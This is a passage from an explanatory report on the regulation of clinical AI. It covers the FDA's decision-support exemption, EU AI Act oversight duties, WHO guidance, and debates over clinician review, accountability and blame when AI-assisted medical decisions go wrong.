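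The WHO's guidance is not binding, but it does address working conditions. According to the summary of it in *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026), hospitals that add AI to overburdened clinical work without adjusting workloads will not get meaningful oversight.

### The FDA's test

In the United States, Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical-device regulation in 2016. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, not patients, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on them. A program that suggests an antibiotic from the written record may therefore be exempt, but software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram is still a device, even if it explains its findings well.

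The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* quotes the FDA's guidance on the exemption as saying that clinicians should be able to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment". The 2022 version of the guidance treated a single, specific recommendation as a reason to regulate the software, partly because clinicians might follow it without enough checking. The FDA loosened this approach in January 2026 and now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

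The FDA's test is whether a clinician *can* review the basis for the software's recommendation, not whether clinicians do so in practice or catch errors when they do. If the software passes, the FDA doesn't examine its accuracy before sale, so the clinician's review replaces the regulator's. That is reasonable for a program that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can look the guideline up. It is harder to justify for a language model, because the reasons it gives may be plausible but not be what produced the answer.

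### Where the duties fall

The table sorts the main duties by point of intervention. The last column covers only software that is exempt from FDA regulation.

| Point of intervention | EU AI Act | Human warranty (WHO and France) | FDA exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Provider makes effective oversight possible | Clinicians and patients help evaluate the system; French designers make it explainable | Developer lets clinicians see the basis for recommendations |
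| Deployment | Hospital appoints trained overseers and checks the input data it controls | Clinicians and patients continue to evaluate the system | None |
| One patient's decision | Overseer can disregard, override or stop the system | French clinicians tell the patient about the device and its findings | Clinician reviews the basis and decides |
| Continued use | Hospital monitors, reports problems and suspends use if necessary | People supervise the system downstream | None |

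The EU rules have the widest reach, but they still depend on a clinician to catch most errors that affect a single patient. They let a system act without a clinician's approval if people can monitor it and step in. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, writes that the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend clinician approval before anyone acts on an AI output, but the wording of Article 14 does not go that far. In practice, though, a clinician's signature may be the easiest way for a hospital to show oversight.

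The FDA's exemption depends on the clinician from the start, and the human warranty also depends on her wherever nobody sets up the supervision that the WHO describes. Unlike Utah's agreement with Doctronic, none of these rules sets a point at which her approval should end.

How well oversight rules work depends heavily on how inspectors check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the software has an override button and that staff have taken a course. The physicians in Pakistan would have passed that inspection, and only an experiment with planted errors revealed the problem.

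### Price's argument against relying on clinicians

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators rely too heavily on individual clinicians, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review. He describes two layers of governance above the clinician. Central bodies such as the FDA set standards and test products, and hospitals test systems on their own patients. But the FDA's guidance leaves much of the judgment to clinicians, and many small or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff to do their own testing. Regulators and hospitals therefore both pass problems down to clinicians, who usually lack the time and expertise to solve them.

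Price describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. It worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings rather than signs of disease. A doctor looking at one prediction would be unlikely to discover this. Price also points out that fewer than 5 per cent of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data, so a doctor often couldn't find out whether a product had been tested on patients like hers.

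Price recommends that, in the short term, regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and continuing support. For example, a radiologist might be responsible for checking image quality but not for judging whether the software is biased against a group of patients.

His long-term proposal is to stop relying on constant clinician oversight. Regulators would test whether a system works with minimal supervision, including in places with little medical expertise, and experts would later audit random samples of its decisions. Such systems could help patients who have no specialist nearby. The Kano experiment supports this standard where specialists are scarce, because advice that users can't filter has to be good enough without filtering.

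Price's example also shows a difficulty with his proposal, because an algorithm that fails at a new hospital could pass a central test based on other hospitals' patients. Somebody would still have to test it locally, which would be hardest for the places with the fewest experts. Random audits help, but a small sample can miss a rare error for months, as the Utah calculations showed.

Testing an AI system on its own doesn't show how it will perform when clinicians use it. If clinicians are going to use the system, regulators need to test it with them.

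### Four conditions for useful oversight

The proposal from Duke and Erasmus MC would keep clinicians involved but require four conditions for their judgment. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen (2026) set out these conditions in an npj Digital Medicine commentary, which Duke Health summarises.

*Knowledge* of the system includes what it is for and where it tends to fail. A hospital can't assume that staff know something just because the software displays it. For example, few staff knew about the displayed breakdown of the Epic score.

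Time to assess the outputs is the condition hospitals can most easily overlook, because it costs money and is not mentioned in the EU rules.

Clinicians need formal *authority* to challenge a recommendation, and they must be able to use it in practice. A junior doctor may be allowed to override the software but still fear having to defend the decision to a senior colleague.

*Practical ability to intervene* means that the clinician can change what happens to the patient. A doctor who discovers a wrong prescription renewal after the patient has taken the pills may lack this ability despite having the other three.

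A hospital could start applying the conditions at purchase, for example by writing the vendor's error rates into the contract and keeping the system switched off until the hospital has set aside time for review. The four conditions help find faults in an arrangement, since failing any one of them can make review worthless. But they don't guarantee good review, because automation bias can persist even when all four are met.

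A clinician can also have authority without knowing when to use it. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The experienced doctor prefers to give none and watch the patient closely, the patient is worried about bleeding, and medical guidelines don't settle which option is right.

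Pozzi and colleagues argue that when a doctor and an AI system disagree, the best response depends on what they disagree about. They therefore reject three general rules that different ethicists favor, which are to have the doctor defer to the system, to let her overrule it, and to bring in a second doctor. Another look at the scan may help if the disagreement is over whether there is a clot, but the patient's wishes matter more than a second reading if it is over how much bleeding risk to accept. The doctor and the system may also both be partly right. A short course of blood thinners would then be a compromise, but an override button only lets the doctor choose between the system's answer and her own.

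### The case for clinician accountability

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend a continuing role for clinicians on different grounds. In an October 2026 commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing treatment is different because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should take. Trials and guidelines often don't fit patients with several diseases, difficult circumstances or unusual goals. Departing from standard treatment can therefore be good medicine, but Parsons and Rodman think someone must be accountable for that choice.

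They also think that a doctor weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose" because she will have to answer for the consequences. A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

This argument supports involving the doctor in the decision more strongly than it supports having her sign it afterwards. Parsons and Rodman themselves say her ownership is real only if she "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves 50 recommendations between appointments has a stake in the outcomes but hasn't reasoned about the decisions.

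Having a stake may also make decisions worse. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a needless test or follow an AI that she believes is wrong. Whether accountability improves care on balance is a factual question that Parsons and Rodman's argument doesn't settle.

Their position is partly compatible with Price's. A regulator could hold the developer responsible for the accuracy of a diagnosis and the doctor responsible for choosing a treatment with the patient. The doctor would then have the kind of limited role Price recommends, and she would use what she knows about the patient. But the two tasks are hard to separate completely. If the AI diagnoses a blood clot that isn't there, even a careful discussion of blood thinners starts from a false premise.

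### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

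Toro-Tobon imagines a doctor examining a patient's thyroid. She judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify and document her decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the lump turns out to be cancer. She didn't build the software and may have had no say in buying it. Her power to override the AI is a weaker safeguard if she isn't protected when she uses it.

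*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party can control. Developers would be responsible for the system's stated purpose, its documented limits and the testing of updates. Hospitals would be responsible for buying the system, testing it locally, training staff and responding to incidents. Clinicians would be responsible for interpreting the output in light of the patient's condition. Under this division, a doctor who ignored an obvious allergy would still be at fault, but not one who couldn't have known that an update had made the software less accurate.

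When responsibility is divided, the developer can blame the hospital's data and the hospital can blame the developer's update, leaving the patient with nobody to turn to. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* therefore recommends that patients be able to identify who is answerable for an important AI-assisted decision, ask a person to reconsider it and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adds that a right to refuse AI means little without a reasonable alternative. For example, a patient who would have to wait six months for a human reader has little choice.

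The way doctors are involved may also affect how the public reacts to mistakes. In vignette experiments from 2026, people reacted less harshly to an error when a physician had worked interactively with the AI, but not when the physician had only checked its output afterward. Injured patients and courts may react differently from people reading a scenario, and milder reactions don't mean that care is safer. Still, a hospital that adds a final sign-off mainly to keep the public's trust may be using doctors' time for little benefit.
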